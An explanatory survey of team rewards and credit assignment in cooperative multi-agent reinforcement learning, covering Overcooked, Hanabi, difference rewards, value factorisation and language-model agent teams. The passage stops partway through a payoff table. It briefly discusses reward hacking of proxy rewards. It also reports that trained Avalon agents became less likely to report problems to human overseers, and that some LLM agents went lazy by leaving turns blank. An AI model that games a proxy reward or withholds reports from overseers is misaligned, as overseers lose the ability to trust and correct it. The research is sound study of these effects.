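# Team-level rewards in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what they leave out

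## What a team-level reward is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and the designer must decide what reward each one gets. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts the options by how the agents' rewards relate to each other. In a competitive setting, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent gains what another loses. In a mixed-motive setting, each agent has its own reward, which partly agrees and partly conflicts with the others' rewards. In a cooperative setting, all agents have the same reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the whole cooperative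 branch of the field by this shared reward.

A team reward is a single number, computed from the team's joint result, that every agent receives in full. If two agents earn 20 points together, each learns from 20 points, not 10. After training, researchers usually evaluate the team by the same number or a closely related one.

### The cooperative Markov game

The usual mathematical model for two agents with a team reward is the two-player cooperative Markov game. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, a study of teams made up of a person and an agent, write it as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R\rangle$:

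- $S$ is the set of states. In a kitchen game, a state fixes where both cooks stand, what they hold and what is in each pot.
- $A = A_1 \times A_2$ is the set of joint actions. A joint action consists of one action from each agent, and both agents act at the same moment.
- $T$ is the transition function, which gives the next state for each state and joint action.
- $R$ is the reward function, which gives a number for each state and joint action. In a general Markov game each agent $i$ has its own $R_i$; the game is cooperative when $R = R_1 = R_2$.

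Each agent follows a policy $\pi_i$, a rule that picks an action in every state. The two policies taken together form the joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$, and training looks for the joint policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s^{t},a_1^{t},a_2^{t})\right]$$

Here $t$ counts time steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 20 that arrives after 50 steps counts for about 12. The expectation averages over the randomness in the game and the policies.

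In this formula, the function $R$ takes both agents' actions as inputs but returns a single number, so the sum has no separate term for each agent's contribution. The formula also assigns a value only to a pair of policies, so we can't say how good $\pi_1$ is until we fix $\pi_2$.

In many tasks no agent sees the whole state, and the model becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which each agent chooses its actions based on the history of its own observations and actions. This makes the best joint policy much harder to find. Amato explains that the worst-case computation is essentially doubly exponential, whereas it is polynomial in the size of the system when every agent sees the whole state.

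### Overcooked and Hanabi

Two games supply much of the evidence on how such teams behave.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, take it out with a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each served soup gives both players 20 points. On every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with the tile in front of it, which covers picking things up and putting them down. The researchers scored games of 400 steps.

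Their five kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room the cooks easily bump into each other. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook an edge in a different part of the work. In Coordination Ring the cooks have to get past each other on a circular path. Forced Coordination splits the job so that neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit either cook can do the whole job by carrying onions around a long counter, but passing them across is quicker. Later work has changed little of this setup. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) uses tomato soup and rewards both players equally for a delivery. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) keeps the five kitchens and the 20 points. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports results for each of the original five kitchens.

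Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, which Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or tries to play one. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand and uses one of eight information tokens. The team recovers a token by discarding a card or completing a stack, and loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order. The score is the number of cards on the stacks at the end, from 0 to 25. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to identify the colour and rank of every card it needs,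 so players also have to work out why a partner chose a particular hint.

Even this simple total depends on how a lost game is scored. Under the published rules, which Bard and colleagues follow, a team that loses its third life scores 0. Many other researchers let the team keep its points for the cards it had stacked. The difference can be large. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) had 20 people each play one game with a bot that had trained only with itself. The pairs averaged 9.15 points, although 17 of the games (85%) ended when the team lost its third life. Under the published rules those 17 games would have scored 0, and the average could not have exceeded 3.75.

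### Training reward, score and goal

"Reward" often refers to the number that drives training, the number reported in the results table, or the outcome somebody wanted. These are worth distinguishing because they differ even in simple experiments.

The training reward is the number the learning algorithm is designed to increase. In Overcooked, an agent that acts at random will almost never complete a soup, so it would have almost no reward to learn from. Carroll and colleagues therefore gave their agents small rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and lifting a soup out with a dish. They reduced these shaping rewards steadily to zero over training, so for much of it the agents learned from a reward that does not appear in any results table.

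The score is the task's own total, which is 20 points per soup in Overcooked or the number of cards stacked in Hanabi. It also differs slightly from the training objective, which discounts later rewards. A soup served at step 390 adds as much to the score as one served at step 40. The score and the objective are closer in Hanabi, where Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* that the game score also acts as the reward function for learning agents.

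Nothing in the program represents what the designer or a human partner wants. Carroll and colleagues wanted agents that coordinate well with people, and used the cumulative reward "as a proxy for coordination ability". Siu and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure some of what the reward leaves out. After each game of Hanabi, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they and the agent had good teamwork, whether they understood its intentions and whether they trusted it, none of which can be determined from the score.

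A proxy reward stands in for what the designer wants and can diverge from it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy more precisely as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that some ordinary "base policy" produces. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among many human-driven ones. The designer wants short commutes and rewards high average speed. Speed and short commutes go together as long as everybody drives the way people usually do. But an algorithm that strongly optimises average speed can produce unusual driving, the correlation can break down, and commutes can end up longer than before. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

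Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They show that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant.

In a kitchen, for example, pairs of people who both try to help probably do make more soup when they cooperate better, so the number of soups is a reasonable proxy for cooperation among them. But training searches far beyond such pairs. It may find a team in which one cook does everything, and for that team the number of soups is a poor measure of cooperation. Whether this counts as reward hacking in the strict sense depends on what the designer wanted, since the result is not a failure if soup was the whole goal.

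### Familiar and unfamiliar partners

Because the return depends on both policies in a pair, an agent's score means little without knowing who its partner was. In self-play, an agent trains or plays a test game with copies of itself. Cross-play is only a test, in which the agent plays with partners it did not train with, who may be other programs or people.

A team's score can depend heavily on whether its agents trained together. Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with. When paired with each other for 10,000 games per pair, they averaged 2.52. Each agent had settled on conventions, arbitrary shared ways of acting, that only its training partner followed.

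Carroll and colleagues explain why wrongly expecting perfect play does more harm in cooperative games than in chess or Go. An opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that expected perfect play, but a partner's mistakes can hurt it. In their small example, the agent aims for a joint payoff of 8, but the human makes the wrong move and both get 1, the worst possible result.

Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work well with an unfamiliar partner from the first game. In Hu and colleagues' strict version of the problem, designers may agree beforehand on a training method, but they then train their agents separately and cannot compare the resulting strategies. In ad hoc teamwork, a related problem, an agent may learn something about its future teammates beforehand; Bard and colleagues recommend letting it watch ten of their games. Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers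 often use cross-play between programs instead, or a "human proxy", a model trained to imitate recorded human play. In both kinds of test, the result is still the team's score.

### Two kitchens with the same total

Suppose cooks A and B spend 400 steps on either side of a shared counter, in a kitchen like Counter Circuit. Three soups take nine onions, three dishes and three trips to the serving area. In the solo kitchen, A does all the work while B stands in a corner. In the passing kitchen, B fetches the onions and sets them on the counter, and A puts them in the pots and serves the soups.

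| | Solo kitchen | Passing kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Onions A fetches from the dispenser | 9 | 0 |
| Onions B fetches from the dispenser | 0 | 9 |
| Onions that change hands | 0 | 9 |
| Soups A serves | 3 | 3 |
| Total reward A receives | 60 | 60 |
| Total reward B receives | 60 | 60 |

The pace is realistic for one person. Carroll and colleagues estimate that a human playing Counter Circuit alone can earn roughly 180 points in about 1,200 steps, or three soups per 400 steps. Discounting does not distinguish the kitchens either. If both pairs serve at steps 130, 260 and 390, each has a discounted return of about 7.3 at $\gamma = 0.99$. When the reward depends only on deliveries, any two games with deliveries at the same steps have the same return, whatever else happened in them.

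So the 60 points do not show who acted and who waited, or whether anyone accepted help. For example, in the solo kitchen, B could set an onion on the counter and A could walk past it to fetch another, and the total would stay the same. A partner who always goes round the counter the same way can also finish with the same total as one who keeps changing direction, though the second is much harder to plan around. In Hanabi, two teams with 18 points may differ in how many lives they lost and how many hints they misread.

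Passing is faster when it works, as Biswas and colleagues point out, so a practised pair in the passing kitchen should make more soup than the solo kitchen and score higher. But a quicker soloist could reach the same score. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make soup alone, so any score above zero proves that both did something. Biswas and colleagues distinguish tasks like this, which require cooperation, from tasks that one member could finish alone. In the second group, a team can earn similar rewards whether one partner is idle or active, and a person may make up for an agent that does nothing.

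Rewarding only delivered soup is the designer's choice, not a requirement of the Markov game. $R$ takes both agents' actions as inputs, so a designer could write a reward function that rewards passing an onion or penalizes standing still.

### Why designers use a team reward

Designers have good reasons to use a team reward. It is simple to write, often a single line of code, and it is based directly on the shared goal, so a team meant to serve soup earns points for serving soup. The designer does not have to decide in advance who should fetch onions and who should serve, and the agents can find a division of labour that the designer had not thought of.

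A team reward also gives the agents no reason to compete, because nothing can raise one agent's return while lowering its partner's. If only the cook who serves a soup received the 20 points, each cook would do best to stand by the pot with a dish in hand, and neither would gain anything by fetching onions for the other. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, as Du and colleagues grant, but they lead to social dilemmas, in which what benefits each agent is bad for the group.

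A shared reward is also technically convenient because it gives every agent the same value function, the estimate of how much reward lies ahead. A designer can therefore treat the team as one large agent that picks joint actions, and use methods made for a single learner. This works for small teams, but the computation required rises quickly because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two Overcooked cooks with six actions each have 36 joint actions, and four cooks would have 1,296. Larger teams usually need agents that choose separately, and each agent then has to learn from a reward that depends on what all of them did. Du and colleagues note that this reward cannot distinguish an agent that does something useful from one that gets in the way at the same time. Working out how much each agent's actions contributed is the problem of credit assignment.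 Poor credit assignment can produce a lazy agent, which contributes little because its partners' work already earns the reward.

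## How one shared reward teaches individual agents

### From the team's total to one agent's update

Suppose two cooks finish a game of Overcooked with 60 points. Many training methods for such teams are policy-gradient methods, in which each agent goes back over the actions it took and makes them slightly more or less likely, depending on how the game went afterwards. For agent $i$, whose policy has parameters $\theta_i$, the average direction of this change is

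$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i^t\mid s^t)\,\hat R^{t}\right],\qquad \hat R^{t}=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}R(s^k,a_1^k,a_2^k)$$

The term $\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i$ is the change in parameters that would make agent $i$'s own action more likely. The factor $\hat R^t$ is the discounted team reward from step $t$ onwards, which is the same for both agents. Training algorithms normally subtract a baseline from it, such as the average return, so that an action becomes more likely after a better-than-average game and less likely after a worse one.

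However, $\hat R^t$ also depends on everything the partner did. Suppose B puts an onion on the wrong counter, but A serves four soups instead of the usual three. The total is 80, which is above average, so the update makes B's mistake more likely. In another game, B does something useful but A gets stuck, the total drops to 40, and the useful action becomes less likely. Over many games these errors cancel, because A's good games coincide with B's good actions about as often as with its bad ones. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared signal as correct in expectation, but says that as the team grows, the randomness of the other agents obscures each agent's own effect.

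The more teammates B has, the more games it needs to compare its own choices. Suppose one of B's choices is worth 2 points more to the team than another, and each teammate's contribution varies independently from game to game with a standard deviation of 4 points. To measure the difference between the two choices with a standard error of 1 point, B needs 32 games with each choice if it has one teammate, and 288 if it has nine.

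Bagnell and Ng proved a more general result in 2005. In the worst case, an algorithm that learns only from a global reward (their term for a team reward) needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of agents. If each agent also has a local reward, which depends on its own part of the task, some algorithms need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 multiplies the first number by 100 and the second by 3. The second result holds for tasks that split up in this way, and a task in which two agents work on the same soup may not.

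### Local rewards and selfishness

Why not pay each agent for its own results, then? Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, set out what is gained and lost. They treat the team reward as the sum of $N$ local rewards, so the gradient for agent $j$ is also a sum:

$$\nabla_{\theta_j}J=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{\theta_j}J^{i}$$

Here $J^i$ is the expected return from agent $i$'s local reward. An agent that learns from the team reward uses all $N$ terms, while one that learns from its local reward uses only the term with $i=j$. Dropping the other terms removes the noise from its teammates' work, but the gradient then also omits the agent's effect on their rewards. Rewarding only the cook who serves therefore gives the other cook no reason to fetch onions, because the benefit of that help appears only in the dropped terms.

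Le and Ta's method keeps some of the dropped terms. It uses a dependence graph to record which agents can affect each other's next state, and counts a teammate's rewards only from the first step at which the agent's action could have influenced them. If an action at step 10 cannot affect a teammate before step 15, the method leaves out the teammate's rewards from steps 10 to 14 because they are noise. If the graph is correct, leaving out these rewards does not change the average gradient. Le and Ta's upper bound on the number of samples needed is smaller by about a factor of $N$ when the agents never interact, but no smaller when every agent constantly affects every other.

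Le and Ta tested the method on level-based foraging, a grid game in which agents collect food and some items need several agents at once. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. With a separate learner for each agent, the score (an average over the middle half of runs) was 0.66 with local rewards, 0.68 with the global reward and 0.89 with a dependence graph learned from data. When the agents shared a critic, a network that estimates future reward, the scores were 0.58, 0.77 and 0.85, in the same order. The learned graph brought no improvement on SMAClite, a lighter version of a StarCraft combat benchmark. Le and Ta used a simplified way of learning the graph, which they warn may fail where agents affect each other more through their states than through their actions.

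### How an agent becomes lazy

Besides slowing learning with noise, a shared reward can teach an agent to do almost nothing. In 2017, Sunehag and colleagues described how this happens. One agent learns a useful policy while its partner is still exploring, or trying out actions to see what they do. The partner's exploration interferes with the first agent and lowers the team reward. The partner's updates then make those exploratory actions less likely, until the partner hardly acts.

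As a made-up example, suppose A has learned to earn 60 points alone while B stands in the corner. When B tries to help, it blocks A's path in nine games out of ten, and the team scores 40. In the tenth game the help works and the team scores 80. B's attempts therefore average 44 points, 16 fewer than standing still. They would have to succeed in more than half of the games before the updates made B more likely to help, and B stops trying long before it reaches that success rate.

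Credit assignment is accurate in this example, since B's attempts lose the team 16 points on average. A perfect measure of B's contribution would discourage it sooner. B has no incentive to keep practising while it is still unskilled, and a shaping reward for intermediate steps might provide one.

Poor credit assignment is a separate cause of laziness. If agent B stands still while agent A plays well, B can get credit for standing still. A measure of B's own contribution would give B zero credit.

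### Difference rewards and Shapley shares

The difference reward is such a measure. It goes back to work by Wolpert and Tumer around 2001, and its formula is

$$D_i=G(z)-G(z_{-i})$$

where $z$ is a record of what the whole team did, $G(z)$ is the team reward for it, and $z_{-i}$ is the same record without agent $i$, or with a fixed default such as standing still in place of its action. Nothing that agent $i$ does can change the second term. So if a different action by agent $i$ would raise $G$ by 5 points, it also raises $D_i$ by 5 points. But if A serves an extra soup that has nothing to do with B, the 20 points appear in both terms of B's difference reward and cancel.

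Deshmukh and colleagues call an individual reward "factored" if it ranks an agent's actions in the same order as the team reward does, whatever the teammates are doing. Its "opacity" is the variance that teammates add to it. A useful learning signal is factored and has low opacity. The raw team reward is factored but can have very high opacity.

In a kitchen like Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a soup alone. If they make one soup worth 20 points, then $D_A=20-0=20$, because there would be no soup without A, and likewise $D_B=20$. The two difference rewards sum to 40, twice what the team earned, so they would make no sense as a way to divide the points. This doesn't harm learning, because each agent uses its difference reward only to compare its own actions with each other.

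The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does share out the points. Let the agents join the team one at a time, note how much the reward rises when agent $i$ joins, and average this over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of $n$ agents and $v(S)$ is what the group $S$ would earn without the others. Whichever of A and B joins first adds nothing, and the other then adds 20. Averaged over the two orders, each cook's share is 10, and the shares sum to the 20 points the team earned.

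The two measures also differ when the task doesn't need both cooks:

| One soup, team reward 20 | Neither could make it alone | Either could have made it alone, and both worked on it | A made it while B stood still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference rewards (A, B) | 20, 20 | 0, 0 | 20, 0 |
| Shapley shares (A, B) | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 20, 0 |

In the middle case, each cook's difference reward is zero because the other cook would have made the soup anyway. B would also get zero for standing still, so the difference reward gives B no reason to prefer working to standing still. The Shapley value treats both cooks as contributors, but computing it exactly requires working out what every possible group of agents would earn. For ten agents, that is 1,024 groups, including the empty one.

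### COMA, VDN and QMIX

Calculating a difference reward directly requires knowing what would have happened without the agent. In a simulator, this means running the game again. Much of the later work replaces this second run with a learned estimate.

Foerster and colleagues' counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), from 2018, use a central critic that sees the whole state and estimates the team return $Q(s,\mathbf a)$ for a joint action $\mathbf a$. For each agent the method compares the chosen action with the average over everything the agent might have done instead, while the other agents' actions $\mathbf a_{-i}$ stay fixed:

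$$A_i(s,\mathbf a)=Q(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_{a'_i}\pi_i(a'_i\mid\tau_i)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf a_{-i},a'_i)\big)$$

where $\tau_i$ is what agent $i$ has seen and done so far. Suppose B is holding an onion next to a pot. The critic estimates a return of 18 if B puts the onion in, 12 if it stands still and 9 if it walks away, and B's current probabilities for these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 14.4, so the three actions have advantages of +3.6, −2.4 and −5.4. B then becomes more likely to put the onion in, even if A is having a bad game.

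Everything depends on the critic, which has to cover the exponentially growing number of joint actions.

Value factorisation avoids this by building the team's value out of one value function per agent. In Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks (VDN), the team's value is a plain sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_i Q_i(\tau_i,a_i)$$

Training compares only the sum of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ with the team reward, without specifying how much of the 20 points belongs to each. The algorithm finds a split by fitting many games in which the agents did different things. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest $Q_i$. Because the total is a sum, these choices together also maximise $Q_{\text{tot}}$.

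QMIX, by Rashid and colleagues, keeps this convenience with a more flexible formula. A second network combines the individual values, under the condition that

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every agent } i$$

so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's.

A sum can't exactly fit even the values for the soup that needs both cooks. If each cook either helps or stands still, with all four combinations equally common, the best-fitting sum gives 15 when both help, 5 when only one does and −5 when neither does. The true values are 20, 0 and 0. The sum still gives the right joint action the highest value, and a QMIX-style combination can fit these values exactly. But suppose two cooks meet in a corridor and can pass each other only if both keep left or both keep right. Whether left is better for A depends on what B does at the same moment, and neither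 VDN nor QMIX can represent that with a separate value for each cook.

### Credit in language-model teams

Language-model agents work together by writing messages to each other, and often only the final answer receives a reward. Many methods for training them build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. In the simplest version for teams, every agent receives the same score for an attempt.

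*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports lazy agents in a two-agent system called ReMA. One agent plans and monitors, the other carries out the reasoning, and they take turns. Both run on the same model with different instructions. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one message and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but during training the reasoning agent's influence fell towards zero, and it often left its turn blank or copied what the planner had written. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it.

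Zhang and colleagues' explanation, unlike Sunehag and colleagues', is based on ReMA's training formula, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If two attempts earn the same reward, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn carries a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one. Training therefore favours the shorter attempt unless the longer one has a much larger gradient at a given turn. Early in training, attempts in which one agent did very little tended to have fewer turns, so the formula favoured them.

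The researchers' new method, Dr. MAMR, removes this division. It also rewards steps that influence the next step, and teaches the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and restart when that helps. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Dr. MAMR averaged 58.43% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. ReMA, with its lazy agent, averaged 51.97%, which was lower than the 55.08% of a single agent trained with GRPO. On the AMC23 benchmark, Dr. MAMR's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 55.0% when the researchers restored the division, and to 52.5% when they removed the influence reward instead. The influence reward goes beyond credit assignment, because it adds to an agent's learning signal for affecting what comes next, even if that doesn't improve the answer.

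*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward almost directly. In its method, CCPO, a "Thinker" writes out reasoning and a "Solver" uses it to give the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward the Solver gets when it answers alone. The Solver needs a different signal, because without the Solver there is no answer to score.

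With GRPO, CCPO raised MATH500 accuracy over a shared reward for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Other results were mixed. On AMC23, which has 40 questions, one model improved from 20% to 35% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with the shared reward. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO also used more computation, so the small gains are weak evidence.

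Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Trace Is the State* that removing a message altogether raises another problem, because the Solver then works from an input it would not normally see. The comparison therefore measures the value of having the Thinker, but doesn't show whether this particular message was good. Their method, C3, replaces the message with others the same agent might have written, and has the rest of the team finish the task each time. The credit for a message is its average final reward minus the average for the alternatives. This works when the written record contains everything that later agents depend on, because the system can then restart from any point in it.

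Chen and colleagues tested how well different methods ranked alternative messages by comparing their rankings with a reference built from 16 fresh continuations of each message. C3, which used 4 continuations, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, while a critic trained on the same data reached 0.29. Two references built the same way had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the best possible result.

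Each method had the same number of attempts per problem in training and was run with five random seeds. With answers limited to 512 tokens (word fragments), two-agent teams reached 82.8% on MATH500 with C3, 74.5% with one shared score per attempt and 69.3% with a central critic. C3's advantage was smaller in a second experiment, which had a limit of 2,048 tokens and one trained model per method. Averaged over four benchmarks, C3 gained 2.26 points over the starting model and the central critic gained 1.17.

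C3 has to run the team again for every alternative it evaluates. Deshmukh and colleagues' method, COSAC, avoids this by fitting a simple model to attempts the team has already made. In its basic form, the model assigns a separate value to each agent's action and adds these values, much as VDN does. To credit one agent, COSAC compares the agent's action with others it might have taken, sampling how later agents would respond and using the fitted model to predict the reward.

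In one test, four small language models, each with 0.6 billion parameters, answered ten science questions in turn. The researchers chose questions on which the models initially disagreed and had room to improve. When the models were rewarded for correct consensus, the final team reward averaged 0.910 with COSAC (standard error 0.039) and 0.838 with the shared signal (0.043). When they were rewarded for individual correctness, the shared signal did slightly better, at 0.922 compared with 0.903. Both gaps are small given that the test used only ten questions. In a second test, on programming tasks, COSAC cut the average shortfall from a perfect reward during training by 61%, but a single task accounted for 81% of its gain in average reward.

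### Teams that learn from the team reward alone

Several teams of agents have done well without credit assignment, although the results above might suggest that larger teams need it. On the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where a group of units fights a battle together, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) trained each agent separately with PPO, and Yu and colleagues (2022) used PPO with a central critic. Both studies used the team reward and matched methods designed for credit assignment.

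*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites these results as a precedent for a much larger experiment. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work as an organisation. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, and they coordinate through a message board and shared files. All of them run on the same model. For each attempt at a task, the researchers added up the whole organisation's reward, compared it with the rewards from other attempts at the same task, and applied the resulting number to everything the agents wrote, without estimating what each one contributed.

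Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. On a set of olympiad-level proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% as a single agent and 39.0% with up to eight hires. The agents also learned to divide their work differently, and the share of attempts with peer review rose from 40% to 67%. Some of the benefit comes from more computation, since a single agent that could write as much as a whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the organisation's average gain. Zarov and colleagues also penalised the CEO for hiring fewer specialists than it was allowed, so they did not rely on the task reward alone to produce a team.

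This shows that a shared signal can be enough, though better credit assignment might still have let the agents learn from less data.

### When credit assignment helps

Team size probably explains part of the disagreement. Deshmukh and colleagues compared the methods on an artificial task where they could calculate each agent's true credit. They measured regret, the gap between the reward earned and the best possible reward. The shared signal had lower regret than COSAC with two agents (0.116 versus 0.125) but higher regret with ten (0.125 versus 0.102). Le and Ta saw a similar pattern in a movement task, where the global reward worked well for small teams but fell behind as teams grew.

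But the Avalon organisations had up to nine agents, so size can't be the whole explanation. The amount of data behind each update probably matters too. Zarov and colleagues began with 200 groups of 16 attempts per update and later used up to 900 groups. Averaging over thousands of attempts removes much of the noise that would dominate an update based on a dozen. A shared model may also help, because good behaviour learned in one role is available in the others, though ReMA's two agents also shared a model and one still became lazy.

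The credit estimate also has to suit the task, because a poor estimate can be worse than none. Deshmukh and colleagues built a two-agent game that gives a reward of +1 if both agents choose odd numbers or both choose even numbers, and −1 otherwise. As in the corridor, no single choice is good by itself. The basic version of COSAC, which adds up separate values, had a regret of 0.144, compared with 0.104 for the shared signal. When the researchers let the model assign values to pairs of actions, regret fell to 0.084.

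An accurate method for assigning credit to each agent may have little to measure. Chen and colleagues split their data in half and checked whether the first agent's messages ranked in the same order in both halves. The agreement was 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The first agent's choice of opening message made almost no difference by the end of the longer chain.

The number of reward checks a method needs for each update also matters. On Deshmukh and colleagues' artificial task, every method could check the reward the same number of times. C3 used many of its checks on alternatives, which left fewer for updates. Its final regret was 0.244 with two agents and 0.273 with ten, about twice that of the shared signal. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, where restarting partway through an attempt saves work, C3 outperformed the other methods.

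Credit assignment seems most useful when many agents contribute separately, data are limited, and a good estimate of each agent's contribution is easy to get. The comparisons suggest these conditions but don't establish them, because they used different tasks and models.

### The same score, learned faster

Even perfect credit assignment has a limit, which follows from the mathematics. COMA subtracts a baseline from the team's return, and so does the difference reward. For any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the agent's own action,

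$$\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,b=b\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=b\,\nabla_{\theta_i}1=0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. On average, then, the baseline leaves the agent's update unchanged and affects only the noise. Li and colleagues prove the same for CCPO, provided that the Solver's solo answer does not depend on the message being judged. Value factorisation works differently, and a bad fit can lead it to the wrong policy, but it too is trying to predict and maximise the team reward. Chen and colleagues are explicit that C3's credit is exact only "for the terminal reward it is given".

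In Zarov and colleagues' safety tests, the Avalon agents continued to refuse harmful actions almost every time as training went on, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to human overseers. The researchers suspect this was because nothing in training rewarded such reports, though their experiments do not isolate the cause. If they are right, dividing the same reward more accurately among the agents would not have helped, because reporting added nothing to the team's reward.

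The two kitchens with 60 points are a simpler case. In the solo kitchen, B's difference reward is $60-60=0$. Suppose B starts carrying onions to A, which saves A some walking but does not produce an extra soup before time runs out. B's difference reward is still zero, because the total is still 60 and A could have earned it alone. If B's help did lead to a fourth soup, the agents would learn the improvement sooner with credit assignment than with the raw team reward. But while the total stays the same, credit assignment rewards B no more for helping than for standing still.

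## Which behaviour training picks when several earn the same score

A team reward ranks joint policies by their expected return, so when two policies have the same return, the learning process determines which one the agents adopt. The result may depend on the random starting values of the networks, the order in which the agents discover useful actions, or the partners they practise with. These factors can also lead a team to a joint policy that scores well below the best one available.

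### The climbing game

In 1998, Claus and Boutilier published a game that shows this and is small enough to work through by hand. Two players each choose one of three actions simultaneously, without communicating, and both receive the number in the table.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

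The best result is 11, when both play A. But suppose the column player is still exploring and picks each action a third of the time. The row player's three actions then average

$$\frac{11-30+0}{3}\approx-6.3,\qquad \frac{-30+7+6}{3}\approx-5.7,\qquad \frac{0+0+5}{3}\approx1.7$$

so the row player learns to play C. The column player's averages against a random row player are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, and it learns to play C too. The team now earns 5.

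If the players keep adjusting, they can improve a little. When the column player chooses C, the row player does better with B, which gives the team a reward of 6. The column player then does better with B too, which raises the reward to 7. They stop there because a player who tries A alone lowers the team's reward from 7 to −30. If the column player splits its remaining choices evenly between B and C, A is the row player's best action only when the column player chooses A more than 61% of the time.

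This error is called relative overgeneralisation. A learner judges each action by its average result across the actions its partner is currently trying, so it prefers an action that does tolerably with many of them to one that does very well with the right one.

The related term "shadowed equilibrium" describes the payoffs that make the error likely. A joint action is an equilibrium if neither player can improve the result by changing only its own action, as with A–A and B–B here. An equilibrium is shadowed if some one-player departure from it pays less than every one-player departure from another joint action. A departure from A–A can pay −30, while the worst departure from C–C pays 0, so C–C shadows A–A even though C–C pays less than half as much.

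### Passing onions when solo cooking also pays

The same problem can arise in a made-up kitchen where two cooks can pass onions across a left or a right counter, or each can cook alone. If they use the same counter, they make five soups. If they use different counters, they make none, because one cook waits where no onions arrive. If both cook alone, they make four soups in total. If one cooks alone while the other tries to pass onions, the solo cook makes two.

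| | Pass on the left | Pass on the right | Cook alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 100 | 0 | 40 |
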